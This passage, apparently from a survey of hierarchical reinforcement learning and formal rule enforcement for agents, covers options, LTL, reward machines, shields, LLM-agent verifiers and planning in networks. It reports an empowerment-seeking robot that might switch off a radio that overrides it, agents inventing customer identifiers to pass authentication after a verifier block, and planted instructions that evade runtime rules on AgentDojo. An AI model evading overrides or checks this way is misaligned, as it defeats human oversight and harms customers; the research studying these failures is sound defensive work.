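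Spectral methods use the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states are neighbours. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every state. While following an option, the agent receives a reward of *e*(*s′*) − *e*(*s*) for each move from state *s* to state *s′*, where *e*(*s*) is the number assigned to *s*, so the option's policy leads it towards states with higher numbers. In a long corridor, one eigenvector is negative in one half and positive in the other. The option based on it takes the agent from the negative half to the positive half, while an agent that moves at random tends to stay near its starting point. Neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors without listing every state, and researchers have used them in Atari games and three-dimensional mazes.

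These options help the agent explore, but they usually ignore the task's rewards, so they may lead it through a harmful region as readily as a safe one. Klissarov and colleagues describe a version from 2025 that accounts for rewards and explores differently around regions of negative reward. In 2026, Tse and Machado proposed a way to train neural networks to estimate this version's main eigenvector.

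Skill chaining works backwards from the goal, like the calculation of PLANEX's kernels. The agent learns an option that reaches the goal, and learns which states that option reliably succeeds from. Those states become the subgoal of the next option, and so on until the chain extends back to the starting state. Before it can learn the first option, the agent needs a demonstration or some other way of reaching the goal.

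The option-critic method adjusts the policies and termination conditions of all the options directly to increase the task's reward. It uses no subgoals, so none can compete with the task. However, the options often degenerate, so that either each lasts a single step or one runs all the time. The reward does not prevent this, because single actions are enough to solve any MDP. Researchers therefore penalize the agent for switching options, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

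Other methods are based on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence its future. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next *n* actions and the resulting state, over all ways of choosing those actions. If every action has only one possible outcome in each state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *n* steps.

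In 2019, Eysenbach and colleagues published a related method called Diversity is All You Need. It gives the agent a random label *z* to act on and trains a second network to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *q* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label and *p* is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels, the reward is log 8, about 2.08, in a state that gives the label away, and 0 in a state where the network can only guess at random. The agent therefore learns eight recognisably different behaviours without being set a task. These behaviours often cover only a small area, and their effects can be hard to predict.

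An agent that maximises empowerment seeks control over its surroundings before anyone has given it a goal. Having the key increases the office robot's empowerment because it gives access to another room. Switching off the radio might increase it too, because a radio call that overrides the robot's actions makes the future depend less on what the robot does.

### What discovery costs

Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's final performance, the amount of experience it needs and the amount of computation it uses. Using options usually lowers final performance somewhat but reduces the experience needed. An agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn to control its joints, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push. Options that don't suit the problem can also slow learning.

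Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering options often takes more experience and computation than solving a single task directly. Discovery can still be worthwhile if the agent reuses the options in many tasks or can draw on existing knowledge.

They also suggest that options could make agents easier to oversee, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" more easily than a list of forces on a robot's joints. This works only if the options correspond to something people recognise, which not all methods ensure. Even a clear name describes only what an option is meant to achieve, so a person who reads "fetch the key" would not learn about the fallen files.

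Designers can reduce some of the learning required by supplying part of the structure. In Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues (2025), *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the designer groups states into regions, and those regions into larger ones. Each option is meant to take the agent from one region to another, using the options of the layer below. It ends as soon as the agent changes region, even if the agent has entered the wrong one, and its reward depends on how well the change matches the intended one. Arcudi and colleagues found that this system needed much less experience than standard methods in grid worlds. They leave the automatic discovery of regions to future work.

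### Subgoals from language models

A language model can suggest which subgoals are likely to help. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) use one in AgentOWL, a system that receives a series of goals and learns an option for each. When AgentOWL has no reliable way to reach a new goal, the language model picks a subgoal that AgentOWL can already achieve and that should make the new goal easier to reach. AgentOWL then adds an option for getting from that subgoal to the new goal.

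AgentOWL also learns a world model that predicts which of the goals will hold when an option ends. The model consists of short programs written by a language model, with weights fitted to the agent's experience. The agent first learns a policy inside this world model and uses that policy to decide what to try in the real environment. As training goes on, it relies more on a policy learned from real experience, so errors in the world model matter less. A fixed test on the state decides whether the agent has reached the goal, so a poor suggestion from the language model wastes training time but cannot cause a failure to be counted as a success.

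Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three Atari games that are hard to explore and on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They counted a goal as mastered once the agent reached it in more than half of its last 100 attempts. For most of training, AgentOWL had mastered more goals than three other learning methods, although simpler methods were ahead early on in some environments. In most cases, it learned more slowly or mastered fewer goals without the language model's suggestions. The same was true when it learned from every attempt, including those that used options it had not yet learned properly. Such attempts are misleading because an option's results change while the agent is still learning it.

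The options also worked in new combinations. In the block-stacking test, the arm had to put a red block on a green one from 16 starting layouts, one of which was not used in training. AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts from that layout, compared with 73 for a standard learner. In the Atari game Private Eye, it reached three familiar goals from a new starting point in every attempt, but only after it was given an option for returning to the usual starting point. Without that option, its success rates were 2%, 1% and 26%.

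To reduce the data it needs, the world model describes outcomes in terms of the listed goals and starts out biased towards assuming that an option changes only its own goal. This makes side effects easy to miss. The office robot's model, if built this way, would quickly learn that "fetch the key" produces the key. If the list of goals did not mention the files, the model would not directly predict what happens to them. If the list did mention them, the model would need enough data to outweigh its initial bias before it learned that they fall.

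AgentOWL assumes that its goals come in order of difficulty, although it still did better than the other methods when the order was random. It also needs the scene described as a list of objects instead of raw images. Training takes more computation as the number of goals grows, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider the method worthwhile only where computation is easier to obtain than experience.

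## Writing ordered goals and prohibitions in temporal logic

A classical goal describes the last state of a plan, and an option's model describes the state in which the option ends. Neither can express the rule that the files must never fall, which applies to every state along the way. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express it, because LTL formulas are true or false of whole sequences of states. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL to computer science in 1977 to specify how programs should behave.

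An LTL formula combines propositions about single states, such as "robot has key", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and temporal operators. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use four:

| Operator | Written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| next | X *p* | *p* holds in the next state |
| eventually | F *p* | *p* holds now or in some later state |
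| always | G *p* | *p* holds now and in every later state |
| until | *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds in every state before that |

The office task, with its subgoals in order, is "eventually the key, then eventually the door unlocked, then eventually the parcel delivered":

F(key ∧ F(unlocked ∧ F delivered))

Formulas like this one put subgoals in order without specifying how to reach them. Because this one makes fetching the key a subgoal, the robot must fetch it even if a cleaner has already unlocked the office. Such formulas also appear in a theorem about what a capable agent must know about its environment.

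The ordered formula allows the door to be unlocked before the robot has the key. A designer can prevent this by adding (¬unlocked) U key.

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, which suits programs that run forever. Because plans end, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines when an agent's plan is safe using LTL*f*, a variant for finite sequences. In LTL*f*, "next *p*" is false in the last state because no state follows it, and "always *p*" requires *p* to hold only through the last state. "Eventually always *p*" therefore means that *p* holds in the last state.

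### Why a condition on the final state is too weak

The three plans for the office robot take six, seven and eight actions. If every action costs the same, the best plan depends on what the formula requires of the files:

| Requirement | Formula | Shortest plan | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | F delivered | six actions, by the direct route | fall and stay down |
| Deliver it and leave the files standing | F delivered ∧ F G stacked | seven actions, by the direct route with restacking | fall, then stand again |
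| Deliver it and keep the files standing | F delivered ∧ G stacked | eight actions, by the detour | never fall |

A designer who adds "files stacked" to a classical goal gets the second requirement. The robot then knocks the files over and restacks them, because that takes one action fewer than the detour. This may be acceptable if only the state of the hall in the evening matters, but not if someone could trip over the files in the meantime or if restacking puts them out of order, which no atom in the model records.

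The robot takes the detour only when the formula uses "always". Unlike a general penalty for side effects, the formula covers only the conditions it includes. Keeping the radio on would require another formula, G radio.

### From a formula to a plan

A planner can handle such formulas in three steps:

1. It translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many stages that reads the states of the world one by one and tracks what the formula still requires.
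2. It combines the automaton with the model of the environment. Each state of the combined model, called the product, is a pair of a world state and a stage.
3. It searches the product for a plan that ends with the automaton in an accepting stage.

For the ordered office task with the files always standing, the automaton has five stages:

| Stage | What has happened | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 1, when the robot has the key |
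| 1 | the robot has had the key | 2, when the door is unlocked |
| 2 | the door has been unlocked as well | 3, when the parcel is on the desk |
| 3 (accepting) | everything, in order | none |
| Failed | the files have fallen | none |

From any other stage, the automaton moves to "failed" as soon as it reads a state in which the files are not standing. If one state meets several conditions at once, the automaton skips ahead. For example, if the cleaner has already unlocked the door when the robot takes the key, the automaton goes straight from stage 0 to stage 2.

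In the eight-action plan, the automaton stays in stage 0 while the robot walks to the mail room through the back corridor. It enters stage 1 when the robot takes the key, stage 2 when the robot unlocks the door, and stage 3 when the parcel is on the desk. In the other two plans, the automaton enters "failed" after the first action. It stays there even if the robot restores the state of the world by restacking the files.

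The stage thus replaces an extra atom such as "files have fallen at some time", which the modeller would otherwise have to add by hand. However, the model becomes larger. The office has 128 possible states, so the product has at most 640. For longer formulas the automaton can be far bigger, in the worst case doubly exponential in the formula's length.

The same construction works for an MDP. The planner then looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, and this policy may choose different actions in the same world state at different stages.

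### Reward machines

A reinforcement learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't compute a policy in the product in advance, but it can still use the automaton. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. A reward machine is an automaton that also specifies rewards. It consists of a finite set of stages, an initial stage, a set of final stages, and rules for moving between stages and assigning rewards. A separate labelling function determines which propositions are true after each step.

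In the main example, an agent on a grid has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine moves from its first state to its second when the agent gets the coffee. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine stops without giving a reward.

The agent earns a reward for arriving at the office only if it has already fetched the coffee, so the reward depends on the past as well as the agent's position. If the learner also tracks the machine's stage, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP.

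Toro Icarte and colleagues describe three ways for a learner to exploit the machine:

- **Counterfactual experience.** After each real step, the learner works out what the reward and next stage would have been from every other stage, and learns from all of these cases. Suppose the agent wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this is no way to get coffee, but this one also learns how to reach the office once it has some.
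- **One option per transition.** The learner trains an option for each move between stages, such as "get the coffee", and a higher-level policy chooses among them.
- **Reward shaping.** The learner calculates a number Φ for each stage from the machine alone, and adds γΦ(next stage) − Φ(present stage) to the reward for each step. This gives it feedback before it completes the task.

The options can be learned quickly, but they may lead to a worse policy. The option for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter, just as the robot in Dietterich's two-room maze chose the nearest door. With counterfactual experience, the learner converges to an optimal policy if it keeps a separate value for every action in each combination of state and stage and tries them all often enough. Shaping rewards of this form never change which policies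 are optimal, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. A badly chosen subgoal value, by contrast, can keep the office robot reaching for a key it no longer needs.

A reward machine has finitely many stages, so it can't keep a count that grows without limit. For instance, if there is no limit on the number of badges, it can't check that the receptionist robot collects exactly as many as it has handed out. Task hierarchies can express this requirement.

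The coffee machine also gives the same reward, zero, for breaking a decoration as for failing to deliver the coffee. The office formula has the same weakness. If someone closes the back corridor, no plan can both deliver the parcel and keep the files standing. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer standing still to knocking the files over.

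### Shields

One remedy is to enforce the prohibition separately from the goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with a shield, a program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation. The agent otherwise pursues its rewards as usual.

A shield can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The files always stand" is a safety property because the first state with fallen files violates it. "The parcel eventually arrives" is not, because after any finite number of steps the parcel might still arrive. A shield can therefore protect the files but can't make the robot deliver the parcel.

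A program builds a shield by turning the rule into an automaton and combining it with a simplified model of the environment. It treats the result as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows. It then finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in these states.

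Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A monitor that intervened only when the tank was nearly full would therefore act too late. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and leave no margin.

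The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace its choice afterwards if that choice is unsafe. The second arrangement works with an agent that has already finished training and has no information about the shield. But an agent trained under this arrangement may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The model of the environment can be much simpler than the one a planner needs. To protect the files, it has to include the robot's location and the fact that taking the direct route may knock them over. It can leave out the parcel, the rewards and all probabilities. But it must include everything that could happen and that matters for the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents violations as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. If the model leaves out the risk to the files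 on the direct route, the shield will let the robot take that route.

A model of the environment can be too cautious to produce a shield. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe only if the agent has a strategy that works against every possible behaviour of the environment. If a draught might blow the files over at any moment, no state is safe, so no shield exists.

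Probabilistic shields relax the requirement. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program calculates the lowest achievable probability that an agent on slippery ground ends up in lava, and the user sets a threshold for the shield. The program automatically generates the model from a simulated grid world once before training. To model a real office, someone would have to find out the relevant probabilities, such as how often the files fall.

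### What a learner can guarantee

Without an accurate model, an agent has to learn from experience how to satisfy a formula. Yang and colleagues ask when a learner can guarantee a good result by the standard of "probably approximately correct" learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so in every environment, and the number of steps it samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

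They prove that this is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "The parcel arrives within 20 steps" is finitary, while "the parcel eventually arrives" and "the files always stand" are not.

The proof relies on pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. In the simplest pair, an agent starts in state *g* and should eventually reach state *h*. In the first environment, action 1 leads to *h* with a small probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing, while action 2 leads with probability *p* to a dead end. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that keeps choosing the right action is certain to reach *h* in the end. But until the learner has seen some attempt leave *g*, it can only guess which action is right. To be correct with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

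log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if *p* is 0.01 and 1,609 if *p* is 0.001. The learner doesn't know *p*, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because they make distant outcomes nearly worthless. With γ = 0.99, *p* = 0.0001 and a reward of 1 for reaching *h*, the best policy has a value of only about 0.01, so a wrong guess loses at most that much. "Eventually" does not discount delay, so a wrong guess loses the full value of reaching *h*.

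Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on such environments. As *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a nearly optimal policy reliably. Rajeev Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem the same year.

The theorem leaves several ways out, which Yang and colleagues classify by the assumption they give up:

- The designer can set a deadline. If the robot has to deliver the parcel within 20 steps and keep the files standing for those 20 steps, the formula is finitary. The finite-sequence version of LTL helps only if the length of the sequence has a known limit.
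- The learner can report how good its policy is instead of promising a standard in advance. An algorithm from 2019 does this, but in the worst case its report is that the policy may be as bad as possible.
- The designer can supply facts about the environment, such as the smallest probability that any possible transition has. This rules out the environments with an arbitrarily small *p*.
- The designer can replace the formula with a similar objective that is easier to learn. Some versions add a setting that brings the objective closer to the original formula as it approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these versions are learnable at any fixed setting.

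A learner can still do well in a particular environment, but success in training doesn't by itself guarantee near-optimal behaviour with respect to an "always" or "eventually" formula. The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that already has a correct model, since that planner can compute the best policy in the product.

### Formulas that hold trivially

An agent can satisfy many formulas by doing nothing. If the robot never leaves its place in the hall, the files always stand. The rule "whenever the robot has the key, it eventually returns it", or G(key → F returned), holds if the robot never takes the key. Logicians call such cases vacuous. A prohibition therefore needs to be paired with a goal, and a test of an agent's obedience has to measure completed tasks as well as violations.

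In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Sah, Sah and colleagues tested agents built on two small open models in τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers under written rules. A language model acting as a verifier checked each proposed action before the agent could take it. The verifier intercepted rule-breaking proposals in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they completed the task in at most about 21% of cases. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication step.

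The test's design was part of the problem. After three rejected attempts, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, so the verifier, unlike a shield, could not block it. The verifier also checked proposals against the written rules rather than a formal specification.

### Formal rules for language-model agents

Other systems check each action against a formula. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. In one example, a customer asks to return a camera, and an agent using a different safeguard looks up the order before confirming who the customer is. Agent-C requires a successful identity check before the lookup, and the order must belong to the person identified. It tests each call as the model generates it and, if the call would break a rule, has the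 model generate a different one.

On τ-bench, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Enforcing the rules therefore doesn't have to reduce success if the agent gets help finding a permitted action.

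Checking one call at a time can't enforce some rules, such as one that requires an agent to read every file back after writing it. No single call breaks this rule, and by the time the agent declares the task finished, blocking is no longer useful. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the whole plan before the agent acts. A language model writes the plan as a small program with branches, partly from ready-made sub-plans. An automatic verifier then checks that every tool call has its preconditions met, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. If the plan fails verification, the model can revise it up to eight times. A separate monitor checks each call during execution, because the agent may depart from the plan or the verification may be incomplete. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

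He and colleagues compared Soteria with three other enforcement systems on airline, retail and office-software tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models they used, the percentages of completed tasks were:

| Tasks | No enforcement, all completions | No enforcement, rules followed | Best of the other systems, rules followed | Soteria, rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
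| Retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Office software | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

Soteria had no violations with any model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor enforced the same formulas that were used to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The monitor was needed to eliminate violations, since verified plans alone kept only 80% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs on the airline tasks free of them. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence that planning ahead helps.

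Those gains cost money where the agent talks to a customer, because the system writes a new plan at every turn. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents instead of 32. The office-software tasks needed only one plan each, and their cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

There is little independent evidence for enforcement systems. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that researchers usually propose an enforcement system together with a benchmark for it. On a later version of τ-bench, the paper found no significant effect from checks placed before an agent's actions. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims in their survey, including the claims of perfect obedience and the finding about the verifier tax.

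### What the propositions stand for

Every method in this family depends on the labelling function, which determines when a proposition such as "files stacked" is true. The labels can satisfy a formula even when the agent breaks the rule the formula was meant to express. For example, if a program checks the labels only between options, it will evaluate "always stacked" as true even when an option knocks the files over and restacks them before it ends.

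*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks recorded runs of language-model agents against five general rules, such as "every destructive action must follow an approval". On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs overall and 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks.

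The records contained no approvals, so the condition "an approval came earlier" was never true. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, as a list of keywords would have done. Some labels were also wrong because the keyword "ack", meant to detect an approval, matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule about where information such as a payee's details came from. An attacker who planted a single line in the data could make the details look legitimate and evade a simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them stopped this attack without causing more false alarms.

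The formula may also be wrong, especially if a language model translates it from English. In tests by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote planning problems in PDDL with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Leading models write LTL with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but the meaning is again much less reliable. Newer models may do better. A checker can't detect this kind of error because it compares the plan with the formula, not with what the person wanted. If a model translates "keep the files stacked" as F G stacked instead of G stacked, the checker will approve the seven-action plan, in which the robot knocks the files over and puts them back.

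## What learned agents know and how well they plan

A designer writes a classical planner's model of the world, but a reinforcement learner may have only a policy and no hand-written model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent can achieve long sequences of subgoals, anyone who can query its policy can calculate how its environment behaves.

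### The world-model theorem

The environment in the theorem is an MDP without rewards. The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and chooses an action. Richens and colleagues build the goals in three stages, using LTL:

- A simple goal is a set of states, or of states paired with actions, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually.
- A sequential goal ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩ is a list of simple goals that the agent must achieve in order. Its depth is *n*, the number of subgoals.
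- A composite goal is a choice between sequential goals. The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them, and the depth is that of the longest.

The office task, "key, then door unlocked, then parcel delivered", is a sequential goal of depth 3.

The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. For every composite goal of depth *n* or less, the agent must satisfy

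Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · Pr(the best policy achieves the goal)

If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 40% of the time. The definition does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that, for *n* greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

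√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201, so halving it takes about four times as many subgoals. Even a poor agent needs a good model if its goals are long enough. For example, with δ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.1 at a depth of 501.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the office robot succeeds when it reaches for the key, and the robot can hang the key back on its hook. The observer asks for 20 attempts and accepts either of two results, at most *r* successes or more than *r*. The robot can't change its chance of success, so its best strategy is to commit to the more likely result. The true chance of success is 0.9, so the more likely result is "more than 17" when *r* = 17, with a probability of 68%, and "at most 18" when *r* = 18, with a probability of 61%.

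A perfect agent therefore switches from one alternative to the other at *r* = 18, and Richens and colleagues show that its actions reveal the switch. The observer learns that the median number of successes is 18, which puts the probability near 18/20, or 0.9. More attempts give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late because it loses little by choosing the less likely alternative near the median. The error in the estimate therefore grows with δ.

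An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need a model of the transition probabilities. To choose the action most likely to put the key in its gripper at the next step, the robot must know which action is best, but not whether that action works 90% or 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for one-step goals gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

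They also tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on different amounts of random experience. Agents with more experience could handle longer sequences of subgoals, and the models recovered from their policies were more accurate. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest. The theorem guaranteed nothing here, because every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average. That is encouraging for real agents, which also fail at some goals, although this environment was tiny.

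### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a robot in the hall can't see whether the key is still in the mail room. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts.

The environment must also be finite, its probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The office fails the last condition because the robot cannot relock the door or take the parcel back off the desk, and a key that falls through a floor grating cannot be recovered. That condition is needed because the proof has the agent repeat the same action many times.

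The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent at goals that concern the transition in question. A robot that is good only at deliveries could have the same policy whether or not the direct route knocks over the files, so its policy need not reveal that they fall. A robot that could also carry out long sequences of instructions about the files would need a policy that depends on whether they fall. The theorem therefore applies much less to specialists than to general agents.

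An agent could satisfy the definition of a general agent and still be badly wrong about how often a rare event, such as an unlikely accident, happens. For *P* = 0.001, a depth of 51 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues' theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. It starts from an agent that already has the ability and derives what that agent must know. Yang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for "eventually" goals unless the learner has further information about the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents can be reliable over long sequences only in environments whose workings they can feasibly learn.

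### Plans inside trained networks

A policy can contain all the information in a world model without the agent using that information to plan. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether an agent plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards and has no built-in world model. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions.

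They first looked for the plans by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, for each square of the grid. The probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. It did far better than a similar classifier that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move.

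Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans by altering the activations in the network's last layer to represent the longer of two routes. They did this in 200 specially made levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push the last box by a short or a long route. The agent took the long walk in 98.8% of cases and the long push in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% after random alterations of the same size. The network's plans thus influence what the agent does.

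The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker, because it consisted of examples in which the agent replaced a route that ran into an obstacle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism for this in a network of the same design. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box or the player will leave each square. Learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same weights pass these back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it.

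The weights encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a world model that the network learned without being given one. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. Strengthening the weights that extend paths let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

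Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might choose each token without regard to later ones, or it might prepare for a word it is going to write. The best-known evidence of preparation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line. When the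 researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "powerful habit" instead.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to predict the later word from the model's activations is not enough, because this would also be possible for a model that always writes the same word.

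Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take the word after it into account. They tested the Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" reliably. Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly written "a", strengthening those features made "an" much more likely.

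Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme of the second line by altering features at the end of the first, so the larger models planned forward. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Different methods may partly explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen altered only features that a rule had identified as rhyme-related, and they acknowledge that the rule missed many. *What's the plan?* altered activations by the average difference between two sets of examples, which does not depend on finding the right features.

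Preparing for one word is also much simpler than planning a route through several subgoals. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) tested multi-step planning with puzzles that require finding a path through a graph. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and learned only from whether the final answer was right. Very small networks discovered strategies for planning three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt. The best strategy learned in training worked for up to eight steps when Xu tested it on longer puzzles.

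Models can plan much further ahead when they write out their reasoning. On *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave the exact answer in 30.9% of cases when it answered directly and in 80.3% when it reasoned first. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, reached 98.7% with reasoning.

### Language models against classical planners

For several years, researchers who tested language models on planning problems concluded that the models could not plan. The models wrote plausible plans that failed validation, even on small problems. The block-stacking problems in PlanBench, a common test from 2023, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Models did especially badly when researchers replaced meaningful names with random ones, which suggested that the models were relying on familiar words.

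Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp overturned that conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include block stacking, Sokoban, running a lift and delivering packages. The largest block-stacking problems have 477 blocks.

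Each model received the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Planner or model | Solved, original names | Solved, scrambled names |
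|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

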